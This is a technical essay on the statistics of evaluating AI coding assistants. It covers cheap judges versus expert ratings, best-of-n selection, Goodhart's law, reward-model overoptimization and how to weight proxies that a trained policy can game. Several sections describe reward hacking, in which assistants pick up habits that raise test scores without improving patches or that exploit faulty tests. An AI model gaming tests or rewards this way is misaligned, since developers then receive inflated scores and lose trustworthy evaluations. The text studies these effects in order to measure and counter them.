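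The first part of the proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, to show that no unbiased method can improve on prediction-powered inference with the best λ. The largest possible gain is therefore equivalent to multiplying the number of labels by 1/(1 − ρ²).

The second part limits ρ². Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge's verdict is right for 90 of the 100 answers. The judge then makes ten mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers to find. Its verdicts are most informative if it catches all ten wrong answers and also rejects ten correct ones. But even then only half of its rejections are right, ρ² is 0.44, and the labels count for 1.8 times as many. For a model with accuracy *b*, the same calculation gives

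ρ² = (2*b* − 1)/(2*b*),

which is always below one half. The full proof checks the other ways of distributing the judge's mistakes and finds none that breaks the limit. Some are far worse. A judge that approves every answer also agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its verdicts save no labels at all.

The theorem assumes that the developer samples items uniformly at random and wants an unbiased estimate. It also assumes yes/no verdicts, though a similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities. It applies only if the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Developers can therefore save more when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the evaluated model is weak.

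The savings that Dorner and colleagues measured were mostly below the limit. On MMLU, the best possible factor with yes/no verdicts exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and it was often far lower. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never reached it. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects rarely helped. With Claude as the judge of GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in only six subjects. These figures assume unlimited free verdicts, so real savings would be smaller. The Chatbot Arena saving of 60% does not contradict these results, because there the costly rater was itself a language model and the cheap one had learned to imitate it.

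Comparisons between two similar models often fall outside the theorem, because each model wins about half the time and any useful judge agrees with the experts more often than that. But the correlation ρ between the judge's and the experts' ratings may still be low. The automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time. If wins and losses are equally common and the grader's errors are symmetric, ρ is 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32, and ρ² is only 0.10. Using the grader could then reduce the 1,980 expert comparisons per model by at most about 200.

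### When the costly rating is noisy or biased

Cheap ratings can predict real differences between items but not an expert's random errors. In the running example, one expert reading has a variance of 3, of which 1 is real variation in quality and 2 is noise. Free test scores with the best λ remove two thirds of the real variation and none of the noise, so the variance falls from 3 to 2.33, or by 22%. If the experts made no random errors, it would fall from 1 to 0.33, or by 67%. The proxy removes the same amount of variance in both cases, but that amount is a smaller percentage of the total when the experts are noisy.

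Bias in the costly rating is more serious because it carries over into the corrected estimate. If engineers overrate tidy-looking patches, the estimate will converge on their inflated average, and more ratings will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) acknowledges that treating human ratings as the gold standard is a pragmatic choice in many clinical evaluations, where the reliability of those ratings is uncertain.

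If an even better judgment is available for a few items, the developer can apply the correction twice. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) consider a project where a classifier scores every text, two people label a random sample, and an adjudicator gives a final verdict on part of that sample. They first fit a model that predicts the adjudicator's verdict from the classifier's score and the two human labels, and use the adjudicated texts to correct that model's errors. They then use the resulting labels to correct the classifier's scores on all the texts.

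In the experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone, provided the ordinary labels were informative. Adding 23 to 45% more adjudicated labels would have had roughly the same effect. The adjudicator can concentrate on texts where the two people disagree, but must also check some where they agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

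The adjudicator's verdict still defines the target. A developer with no trusted labels can combine several imperfect ratings, but has to assume something about their errors. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) assumes that the errors are independent once the true label and the recorded features of each item are known. The ratings may be biased and differ in accuracy, but no unrecorded feature of an item can make several raters err together. This is a strong assumption for AI judges, which tend to make the same mistakes.

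Some disagreement between raters reflects real differences of opinion rather than error. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) treats the spread of human opinion on an item as the thing to measure. If half of users like an answer and half dislike it, averaging more ratings will not reveal a correct verdict. The developer has to decide whether the target is the average opinion, the range of opinions or the judgment of a particular expert.

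### Test scores compared with maintainers' decisions

In METR's comparison of passing tests with maintainers' decisions, the measured gap depends heavily on how the acceptance rate is adjusted. The AI patches came from five models and addressed 95 issues in scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Before any adjustment, the automated scores were 34.9 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate. Dividing the acceptance rate by 68%, the share of previously merged human patches that the maintainers accepted, reduces the gap to 24 points. For example, a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

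This division assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and never accept bad patches. The standard correction for yes/no verdicts, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, allows for both kinds of mistake:

true rate = (observed rate − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate).

If maintainers also accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw rate of 34% would correspond to a true rate of 41% instead of 50%. The 68% also has a 95% interval of about 55 to 81%, so the 50% could range from 42 to 62% even if maintainers never accept a bad patch. Some adjustment is still better than none, because random mistakes in yes/no verdicts do not cancel in the average. When most patches are good, maintainers have more chances to reject a good one than to accept a bad one.

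METR also calculated its error bars by resampling patches, so they don't account for the possibility that these four maintainers are unusually strict. The overall finding still seems robust, because the gap appeared in all three projects and was similar when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, that difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. If the gap were constant, a developer could measure it once and subtract it from every later score. Because it may change, especially if developers train against similar tests, each new model needs its own sample of expert ratings.

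To save time, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches covering 27 issues and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid patches for only one issue. If 40% of patches fail and 1 in 27 of those is acceptable, the assumption lowers the estimated acceptance rate by about 1.5 percentage points, although 27 issues are too few to rule out a much larger error. The assumption would be riskier on SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI found overly strict tests.

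When the assumption holds, experts can review far fewer patches. Suppose 60% of an assistant's patches pass the tests, and maintainers accept half of these and none of the rest. Reviewing a random sample of all patches and correcting it with the test results reduces the number of reviews needed by up to 29%. Reviewing only patches that pass reduces it by 57%, because no reviews are spent on patches with a known outcome. The reduction shrinks as assistants get better at passing tests. If 95% of patches pass and maintainers still accept only half of those, reviewing only the passing patches reduces the number of reviews by just 10%.

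## What harder selection does to the best weights

Large scoring errors in a patch's favour are rare overall but common among the top scores. A developer who draws many patches for each task and keeps the best-scoring one will therefore often keep a patch whose score is much too high. We assume for now that the assistant does not learn from its scores, so drawing more patches only makes the selection stricter.

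Goodhart's law goes back to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about using statistical patterns for control, but most people know a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants:

- Regressional: choosing a high score also chooses a lucky error.
- Extremal: very high scores occur in conditions where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind is too strong for the instrument measuring it.
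- Causal: someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not carry over to the goal, as doctors did when they suppressed extra heartbeats.
- Adversarial: another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses how harm can also arise when a proxy omits something valuable that competes with the measured features for limited resources. The running example has so far included only the regressional variant. Strategic manipulation requires a system that responds to the score, and it affects the weights differently.

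### Best-of-*n* with normal errors

In best-of-*n*, a larger *n* means more pressure. If quality and errors are normal and a score has correlation ρ with true quality, a patch that scores *z* standard deviations above average has an expected quality of ρ*z*. Let *m*ₙ be the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. Then

expected quality of the selected patch = ρ × *m*ₙ.

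| *n* | *m*ₙ | KL divergence | Tests alone | One expert reading | Best blend of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 0.89 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 2.05 | 1.45 | 2.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 2.65 | 1.87 | 2.74 |

Since *m*ₙ is the same for every score, the blend with the highest correlation is best at every *n*. The developer should keep 80% of the weight on the tests and 20% on the single reading, whether drawing ten patches or a thousand. (Chou's stricter significance threshold did change the weights, but only because that threshold rises with the noise in the blend.)

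Harder selection does increase the loss from using one expert reading instead of the tests, from 0.37 at *n* = 10 to 0.78 at *n* = 1,000. A developer relying on one reading per patch would have to draw about 3,000 patches to match what the tests achieve with 100.

The third column shows the usual measure of pressure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs from the original one, and for best-of-*n* the standard formula is

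KL divergence = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

in units called nats. To derive it, place every output on a scale *u* from 0 to 1 by the rank of its score. A single draw has density 1 everywhere on this scale, while the best of *n* draws has density *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average, over selected outputs, of the log of the ratio between these densities, which is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*. Among selected outputs, log *u* averages −1/*n*, which gives the formula.

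*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, not the exact value earlier papers had claimed. The formula is accurate when each possible output is so unlikely that *n* draws rarely contain repeats. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large *n* is.

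In the normal case, *m*ₙ is within about 10% of the square root of twice the divergence, so the divergence needed grows roughly with the square of the gain. OpenAI reports that it could typically train models for tasks such as summarisation to a divergence of about 10 nats before true performance began to fall. Best-of-*n* would need about 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence.

### Why the winner's score is too high

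If the developer selects the best of 100 patches using one expert reading of each, the winner's reading averages 4.34 but its true quality averages only 1.45, so two thirds of the apparent quality is luck. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

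A fresh reading corrects the estimate because its error played no part in the selection. Fresh readings of the winner will average 1.45. A developer with estimates of the error variances could instead multiply the original reading by one third, but fresh readings are right on average even if those estimates are wrong. The fresh readings must come from the experts, because rerunning the tests would return the same score. The winner on the tests has an average score of 3.07 but an average quality of 2.05.

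Remeasuring only the winner shows how good it is, but to make a better choice the developer has to remeasure several leading candidates. Having experts read each of 100 patches twice takes 200 readings and gives an average quality of 1.77. Having them read each patch once, then read the ten that scored highest nine more times each, takes 190 readings and gives about 2.1.

### One faulty output in a thousand

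Now suppose one patch in 1,000, regardless of quality, triggers a fault in the tests that adds 10 to its score. The chance that *n* patches include at least one such patch is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% at *n* = 10, 10% at *n* = 100 and 63% at *n* = 1,000.

On ordinary patches the fault is almost invisible. It lowers the correlation between the tests and true quality from 0.816 to 0.791. If the developer recalculated the weights with the larger error variance, the tests' share in a blend with one expert reading would fall only from 80% to 77%. Selection has a much larger effect:

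| Average quality of the selected patch | *n* = 10 | *n* = 100 | *n* = 1,000 | *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, no fault | 1.26 | 2.05 | 2.65 | 3.14 |
| Tests, with fault | 1.24 | 1.85 | 1.12 | 1.23 |
| Blend with 1 expert reading, with fault | 1.29 | 1.92 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| Blend with 40 expert readings, with fault | 1.50 | 2.45 | 3.16 | 3.75 |

The blend with one reading per patch puts 80% of the weight on the tests, so the fault adds 8 to the blended score. The best of a thousand normal patches scores only about 3.8, so the faulty patch wins nearly every time. With 40 readings per patch, the tests get 9% of the weight and the fault adds 0.9, so at *n* = 1,000 the blend selects a faulty patch only about 1% of the time. But this requires 40,000 readings for a single task.

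Capping the test score takes far fewer resources. Suppose the developer treats every score above 3 as 3, which affects about 0.7% of normal patches. At *n* = 1,000, choosing at random among the patches tied at the cap gives an average quality of 1.99, up from 1.12. Blending the capped score with one expert reading per patch raises the average to about 2.6, because the readings separate good patches at the cap from faulty ones.

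A cap also discards information. Without the fault, capping the tests at 3 would reduce the average quality from 2.65 to 2.27. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, warn that capping can misstate the goal when very large values are real. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

The developer can also remeasure a shortlist. Suppose experts give ten readings to each of the 20 patches with the highest test scores, and the developer chooses the patch with the highest expert average. This takes 200 readings and gives an average quality of about 2.9. Taking one reading of every patch and choosing by the uncapped blend takes 1,000 readings and gives an average quality of 1.16. The tests should have no weight in the final choice from the shortlist, because even the 29% weight they would usually get alongside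 ten readings would give a faulty patch an advantage of 2.9.

With such a fault, no fixed weighted sum is best, because a test score above about 6 is more likely to come from the fault than from real quality. A developer who knew about the fault would therefore rely on ordinary test scores and ignore those above about 6.

### When more selection is harmless, useless or harmful

The long-run effect of selection depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. A normal variable that is at least four standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above. Because extremes are so rare, a very high score most likely combines fairly high quality with a fairly large error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability falls more slowly than any exponential, a very high score most likely combines ordinary quality with one enormous error. *When is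 Goodhart catastrophic?* uses this comparison to argue that a proxy with normal errors is inefficient but still useful.

Kwa and colleagues prove two similar results. The proxy is *V* + *X*, where the error *X* is independent of *V*, and the developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold *t*.

- Suppose *X* is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), *V* has a finite mean, and the tail of *V* is lighter than that of *X* by more than a factor of *t*. As *t* rises, the expected quality of the kept outputs returns to the average for all outputs.
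- Suppose the tail of *X* shrinks faster than any exponential and *V* has no upper limit. The expected quality then grows without limit.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out the corresponding results for best-of-*n* when quality has a maximum.

| Error in the proxy | Expected quality as *n* grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
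| Exponential tail, independent of quality | Levels off below the maximum |
| Heavy tail, independent of quality | Returns to the average without selection, after any early gains |
| Normal, with the largest variance on poor outputs | Can end below the average without selection |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. They show that a high correlation guarantees little if quality is bounded and the errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As a rough guide, keeping less than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive at a correlation of 0.99, and safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. With normal errors there is no such limit, even at the tests' correlation of 0.816.

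These results apply to the limit of very strong selection, which may be far from any *n* that a developer uses. The fault in the running example has a fixed size, so it meets the conditions for unlimited improvement. Yet average quality under the tests peaks at about 1.87 near *n* = 150 and falls to about 0.72 near *n* = 2,500 before rising again. It recovers because the developer is by then choosing among several faulty patches, which the tests still rank correctly.

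#### When errors depend on quality

Independence is the least realistic assumption in these theorems. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that complicated plans probably have larger effects, good or bad, and are harder to evaluate. A reviewer commenting below the post objects that independent noise is a poor model of the usual worry, which is that a proxy works in familiar situations and fails in others.

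Stricter selection can lower quality even when the errors are unbiased. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has a heavier tail on worse outputs. As selection gets stricter, expected quality falls without limit, because extreme scores come from the outputs where extreme errors are most common, which in this case are the worst ones.

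Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, quality and error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. Among outputs that score above a high threshold *m*, expected quality is approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

For the tests, *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0, so two thirds of a very high score is real quality. Dependence changes this fraction but not the pattern, provided that quality varies more than the error does. As the threshold rises, the proxy becomes almost useless for ranking the outputs that pass it, but their quality keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign.

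In the second case, quality is never negative, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger on worse outputs. Stricter selection then drives expected quality down to zero. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. To judge the danger, a developer therefore needs to know which outputs get the large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of both groups are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

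*n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, this happens at about *n* = 260. If the incorrect answers' standard deviation is 1.5, it happens at about *n* = 7. Such a small change in spread could easily go unnoticed in a benchmark that reports only average accuracy.

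### What happened when researchers selected on reward models

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, because collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with each proxy and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

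As *n* grew, the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve was close to

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, where it still predicted well. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

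They attribute the loss measured by α mainly to the regressional variant and the decline measured by β mainly to the extremal one. Normal independent errors would make the gold score lag behind the proxy's but could not make it fall. They fitted a different formula for reinforcement learning, *d*(α − β log *d*), and found that reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare pressure between training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

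The decline is hard to explain by heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores an open reward model, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 answers looked approximately normal. If the errors were also light-tailed and independent of quality, their theorem would rule out a permanent decline. They suggest that errors and quality are dependent, because the features that raise a proxy's score most may themselves be undesirable. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

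#### Label noise and small training sets

The gold model's labels in the 2022 experiments contained no random mistakes. Khalaf and colleagues tested the effect of adding some, using the same 12,600 answers per prompt as Coste and colleagues. They trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, either with correct labels or with 25% of them flipped, and repeated each run with four random seeds.

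The rise and fall in true reward, which the paper calls inference-time reward hacking, was stronger with label noise and easier to see with smaller training sets. It sometimes occurred with clean labels too, so removing label noise would not have fully prevented it. In some runs the true reward fell from the start, and the best policy was to pick an answer at random. In others the true reward fell or stayed flat over a range of *n* and then rose.

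Their explanation for the effect of small training sets is tentative. A proxy trained on little data may have errors that vary sharply between answers, so a small *n* brings gains before the worst errors appear. With more data, a flawed proxy's errors may appear immediately, so the true reward falls without rising first. A proxy whose curve has a clear peak is therefore not necessarily worse than one whose curve falls from the start.

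#### Choosing how hard to select

Khalaf and colleagues' remedy, HedgeTune, uses outputs that have both proxy scores and true rewards. It converts the proxy scores to ranks, estimates how the true reward varies with rank, and finds the *n* at which further selection stops helping. It can also tune a softer rule that draws *n* outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The choice is random when λ is 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-*n* as λ grows. In a test where the proxy misranked only the top 5% of answers, the tuned soft rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-*n* from about *n* = 50 onwards.

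The method relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as *n* grows, which is too strong as a general claim. The faulty tests produce a peak near *n* = 150 and a trough near *n* = 2,500, and bounding quality would not remove either. Gui and colleagues give a safer version, in which the curve of true reward against *n* has no more turning points than the curve of true quality against score rank. If quality rises with rank and then falls, the reward has a single peak, and the developer can stop increasing *n* there.

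Best-of-*n* uses only the top of that relation. At *n* = 64, about half the selected outputs come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until *n* approaches 1/δ, as in the running example. Data from small pools of candidates therefore can't show that a larger *n* is safe.

In their tests on public data, with 32 answers per prompt and 65 combinations of task and reward model, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. This is reassuring for small *n*, but 32 answers per prompt reveal little about faults that affect one answer in a thousand. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per mathematics problem, one reward model did well when it was given the question. When it was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at *n* = 4 and had dropped 6 percentage points by *n* = 256.

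Some methods try to do without true rewards. Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the proxy scores, assume that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers, and stop before the predicted decline. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) selects aggressively when the scores are light-tailed and cautiously when they are heavy-tailed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall on a set of school mathematics problems, and warns that too much caution rejects unusual but better answers. Scores alone can't show whether an extreme score belongs to a good output or a bad one, so these methods depend on assumptions that only a more valid measurement can check.

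It is most informative to measure the outputs that selection would choose. If experts read 50 random patches, there is a 95% chance that none of them has the fault. If they instead read 50 winners from different tasks, each the best of 1,000 on the tests, the readings would average about 2.65 without the fault and about 1.12 with it. The standard error is about 0.3, so 50 readings would be enough to detect the fault.

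## Setting weights when the proxy can be gamed

Tests sometimes overrate a fixed assistant's patches by chance, but training the assistant on the test score makes such errors more common. If a habit improves test results without improving the patch, the assistant will tend to pick it up, and more so when the tests carry more weight. The tests' error variance therefore depends on the weight the developer chooses, so the developer can't measure the variance first and then set the weight.

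With four expert readings per patch, the tests and the experts both have an error variance of 0.5, so precision weighting gives them equal weight. Suppose gaming then raises the tests' error variance to 4. Their precision falls from 2 to 0.25, and the ratio of test weight to expert weight changes from 1:1 to 1:8. But the variance reached 4 when the tests had half the weight. When they have only a ninth of the weight, gaming them earns much less reward, so the variance falls and the tests should get more weight than 1:8 gives them.

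### A score that people can manipulate

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse this circular problem for a designer who allocates something that people want. A search engine, for instance, tries to rank websites by relevance but sees only text and metadata that the owners can adjust. Each site has a natural action η, which is the data it would produce if the ranking ignored the data. It also has a gaming ability γ, which reflects the owner's skill at search-engine optimisation or interest in it. The designer sets

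allocation = *β* × observed action + constant,

and people respond with

observed action = η + *mβ*γ,

where *m* describes how easy the data are to manipulate in general. The response is proportional to *β* because each unit of distortion gains *β*, while the cost of distortion grows with its square.

If everyone had the same γ, the designer could subtract the same amount from every observation and recover η exactly. Differences in γ prevent this, because a high observation may come from a relevant site or from an owner who is good at gaming.

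The designer wants the allocation to be close to η. The expected squared error has two parts:

- Information loss is the error that would remain if the designer made the best linear use of the data.
- Misallocation loss is the extra error from using a different *β* than a regression on those data would give.

Suppose *m* and both variances are 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated. The observations then have variance 1 + *β*², regressing η on them gives a slope of 1/(1 + *β*²), and the information loss is *β*²/(1 + *β*²).

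| Designer's policy | *β* | Regression slope on the resulting data | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Refitted until stable | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Optimal | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Frankel and Kartik illustrate the result with the rounded values 1, 0.7 and 0.6. A naive designer runs the regression before anyone has a reason to game the proxy, and uses the resulting slope of 1. Using that slope does no better than ignoring the data and giving everyone the same allocation. Refitting helps a great deal. Successive regressions give slopes of 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and the slope eventually settles at 0.68.

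That weight is still too high. At 0.68 the misallocation loss is at its minimum of zero, so a small cut in *β* barely raises it. The same cut reduces gaming, which lowers the information loss roughly in proportion to the cut. The designer therefore gains by lowering *β* from 0.68 to 0.59.

A weight of 0.59 is hard to maintain. The data are cleaner at that weight, and a new regression gives a slope of 0.74. A designer who acts on this estimate will raise the weight, provoke more gaming and end up back at 0.68. The optimal policy therefore requires the designer to commit to a weight below the estimated slope.

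When η and γ are uncorrelated, Frankel and Kartik show that the optimal weight is always at least 79% of the stable one, so refitting alone provides most of the benefit. Commitment can matter far more when the worst candidates game the most, as when sellers of poor products buy fake reviews. In an extreme case, the optimal weight is nearly perfect even though the stable one is almost useless.

The conclusion can reverse if the designer values gaming ability itself. For example, a college may want students who prepare well for exams, since they will take more of them. With *m* = 1 and no correlation, the optimal weight exceeds the stable weight when gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what the designer wants to predict.

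### Refitting compared with anticipating

The same reasoning applies to the tests in the running example. Let *w* be their weight in the blend, and suppose gaming adds variance in proportion to *w*²:

error variance of the tests = 0.5 + 14*w*².

The 14 makes the variance equal 4 at *w* = 0.5, as before. Equal weights now give the blend an error variance of 1.13, worse than the 0.50 from using the experts alone.

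A developer who refits after each round of training will first cut *w* from 0.50 to 0.11. Gaming then nearly stops, the tests look good again, and the next regression raises *w* to 0.43. The following regressions give 0.14, 0.39 and 0.16, converging very slowly on 0.26. If gaming were slightly stronger, so that the variance at equal weights exceeded 4.5, *w* would never settle and would end up alternating between a high value and a low one.

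A developer who anticipates the response chooses *w* to minimise

*w*²(0.5 + 14*w*²) + 0.5(1 − *w*)².

The solution is a weight of 0.22, which is what precision weighting would give if the variance due to gaming were twice its actual size. The variance is doubled because gaming already adds noise to the score and a higher weight would lead to more gaming.

| Expert readings per patch | Weight on tests, ignoring gaming | Weight that refitting leaves unchanged | Weight that anticipates gaming |
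|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

With four readings, the blend's error variance is 0.371 at the stable weight and 0.361 at the anticipating weight. The difference is small, but using the anticipating weight also lets the developer avoid several rounds of training with bad weights. With 40 readings, the tests have so little weight that gaming hardly matters.

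### Several signals that differ in how easily people game them

The experts in this calculation can't be fooled, but Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, considers a score made of several features, all of which people can distort. For example, a credit score may combine the length of a borrower's credit history with the share of available credit in use, which a borrower can lower by spreading spending over more cards.

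The clearest results concern features that each equal true quality plus an independent error plus distortion. The distortion on a feature is its weight times the person's ability to distort it, and that ability is unrelated to quality. Ball considers only linear scores. Suppose quality has variance 1 and two features are equally accurate, each with an error variance of 1. The ability to distort them varies between people, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first feature and 2 for the second. Solving Ball's equations gives these weights:

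| How the designer sets the weights | First feature | Second feature | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring gaming | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.395 |
| Refitting until stable | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Committing in advance | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

Gaming shifts weight toward the first feature, and commitment shifts it further. Commitment also lowers both weights, so the decision responds less to the data. The shift toward the first feature depends on how much the ability to distort varies from person to person. If everyone could inflate the second feature by the same large amount, the designer would subtract that amount and give the second feature more weight than the first, because distortion of the first would still vary.

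Each weight should be lower than a regression on the current data suggests. If people can distort two features equally well, the more accurate feature needs the proportionally larger cut, because its accuracy gives it a high weight, which attracts more gaming. It still ends up with more weight than the less accurate feature.

Ball also studies a case where the designer can't control the decision. A credit bureau publishes a score and a bank decides how to use it. If the bureau lowered both weights, the bank would notice and scale the scores back up. The bureau can still improve accuracy by changing the ratio between the weights. In the example, the best weights are 0.350 and 0.273, whereas a bank that saw the features themselves would use 0.335 and 0.289. The bureau therefore gives the first feature more weight than the bank would and the second less, and the bank can't undo this because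 it sees only the score.

These results depend on the features' errors being unrelated. When features share errors, some of the best weights may be negative, as with the long patches earlier. The approach has some practical support. In a field experiment that Ball cites, Björkegren and colleagues estimated a similar model and found that its decision rule outperformed one trained without regard to manipulation.

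For a coding assistant, this means the tests should lose weight only if they are easier to exploit than the reviewers. If the policy learned in training to exploit both equally readily, and the resulting score inflation varied as much from patch to patch for reviewers as for tests, the best blend at four readings would again be equal weights.

### Paying for several tasks

A policy can also game a proxy by neglecting work that the proxy doesn't measure. If it writes only what the tests check, it has stopped doing other things the developer wants, even though it hasn't corrupted the test score. Economists have studied this problem in how people are paid. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity,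 creative thinking and writing.

In their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. Leaving risk aside, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

value of measured effort − (value of unmeasured effort × effort displaced).

The last term is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. If unmeasured effort is worth twice as much as measured effort, and each extra unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of it, the best rate is zero, however precise the measurement. If more effort on one task leads the worker to put more into the other, the term is negative and the best rate is higher than the measured task alone would justify.

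#### Congruity and noise

When there is more than one measure, the employer has to consider which tasks each one rewards as well as how noisy it is. Feltham and Xie worked out the optimal pay for this case in 1994. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, splits the result for a single measure into three factors:

surplus = ideal surplus × congruity × precision factor.

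Surplus is the value of the work minus the worker's effort and the cost of risk. Congruity is how closely the effort a measure encourages matches the effort the employer wants, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the tasks are independent and equally costly, it is the squared cosine of the angle between two vectors, one listing what each task adds to the measure and the other what each task adds to true value. The precision factor falls as the measure gets noisier and as the worker becomes more risk-averse.

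Suppose a programmer has two tasks, making code work and making it maintainable. Each unit of effort on either task adds 1 to the value of the code, and the burden of each task is half the square of the effort spent on it. Surplus, which is value minus burden, peaks at 1 when the programmer spends one unit of effort on each task. Test scores depend only on the effort spent making the code work, so they have a congruity of 0.5, and they have no noise. Review scores are noisy but have a congruity of 1 because they depend equally on both tasks.

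The programmer's effort on working code equals the weight on tests plus the weight on reviews, and effort on maintainability equals the weight on reviews alone. Noise in the reviews makes the programmer's pay unpredictable, and the employer has to compensate for that. This costs the employer *R*/2 times the squared weight on reviews, where *R* is the programmer's risk aversion times the noise variance of the reviews.

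Effort on working code should be 1, and the tests can supply whatever incentive the reviews leave out at no risk. So the weight on tests is 1 minus the weight on reviews. If *s* is the weight on reviews, the employer then chooses it to maximise

*s* − *s*²/2 − *Rs*²/2,

which gives *s* = 1/(1 + *R*).

| *R* | Weight on tests | Weight on reviews | Surplus, tests alone | Surplus, reviews alone | Surplus, both |
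|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
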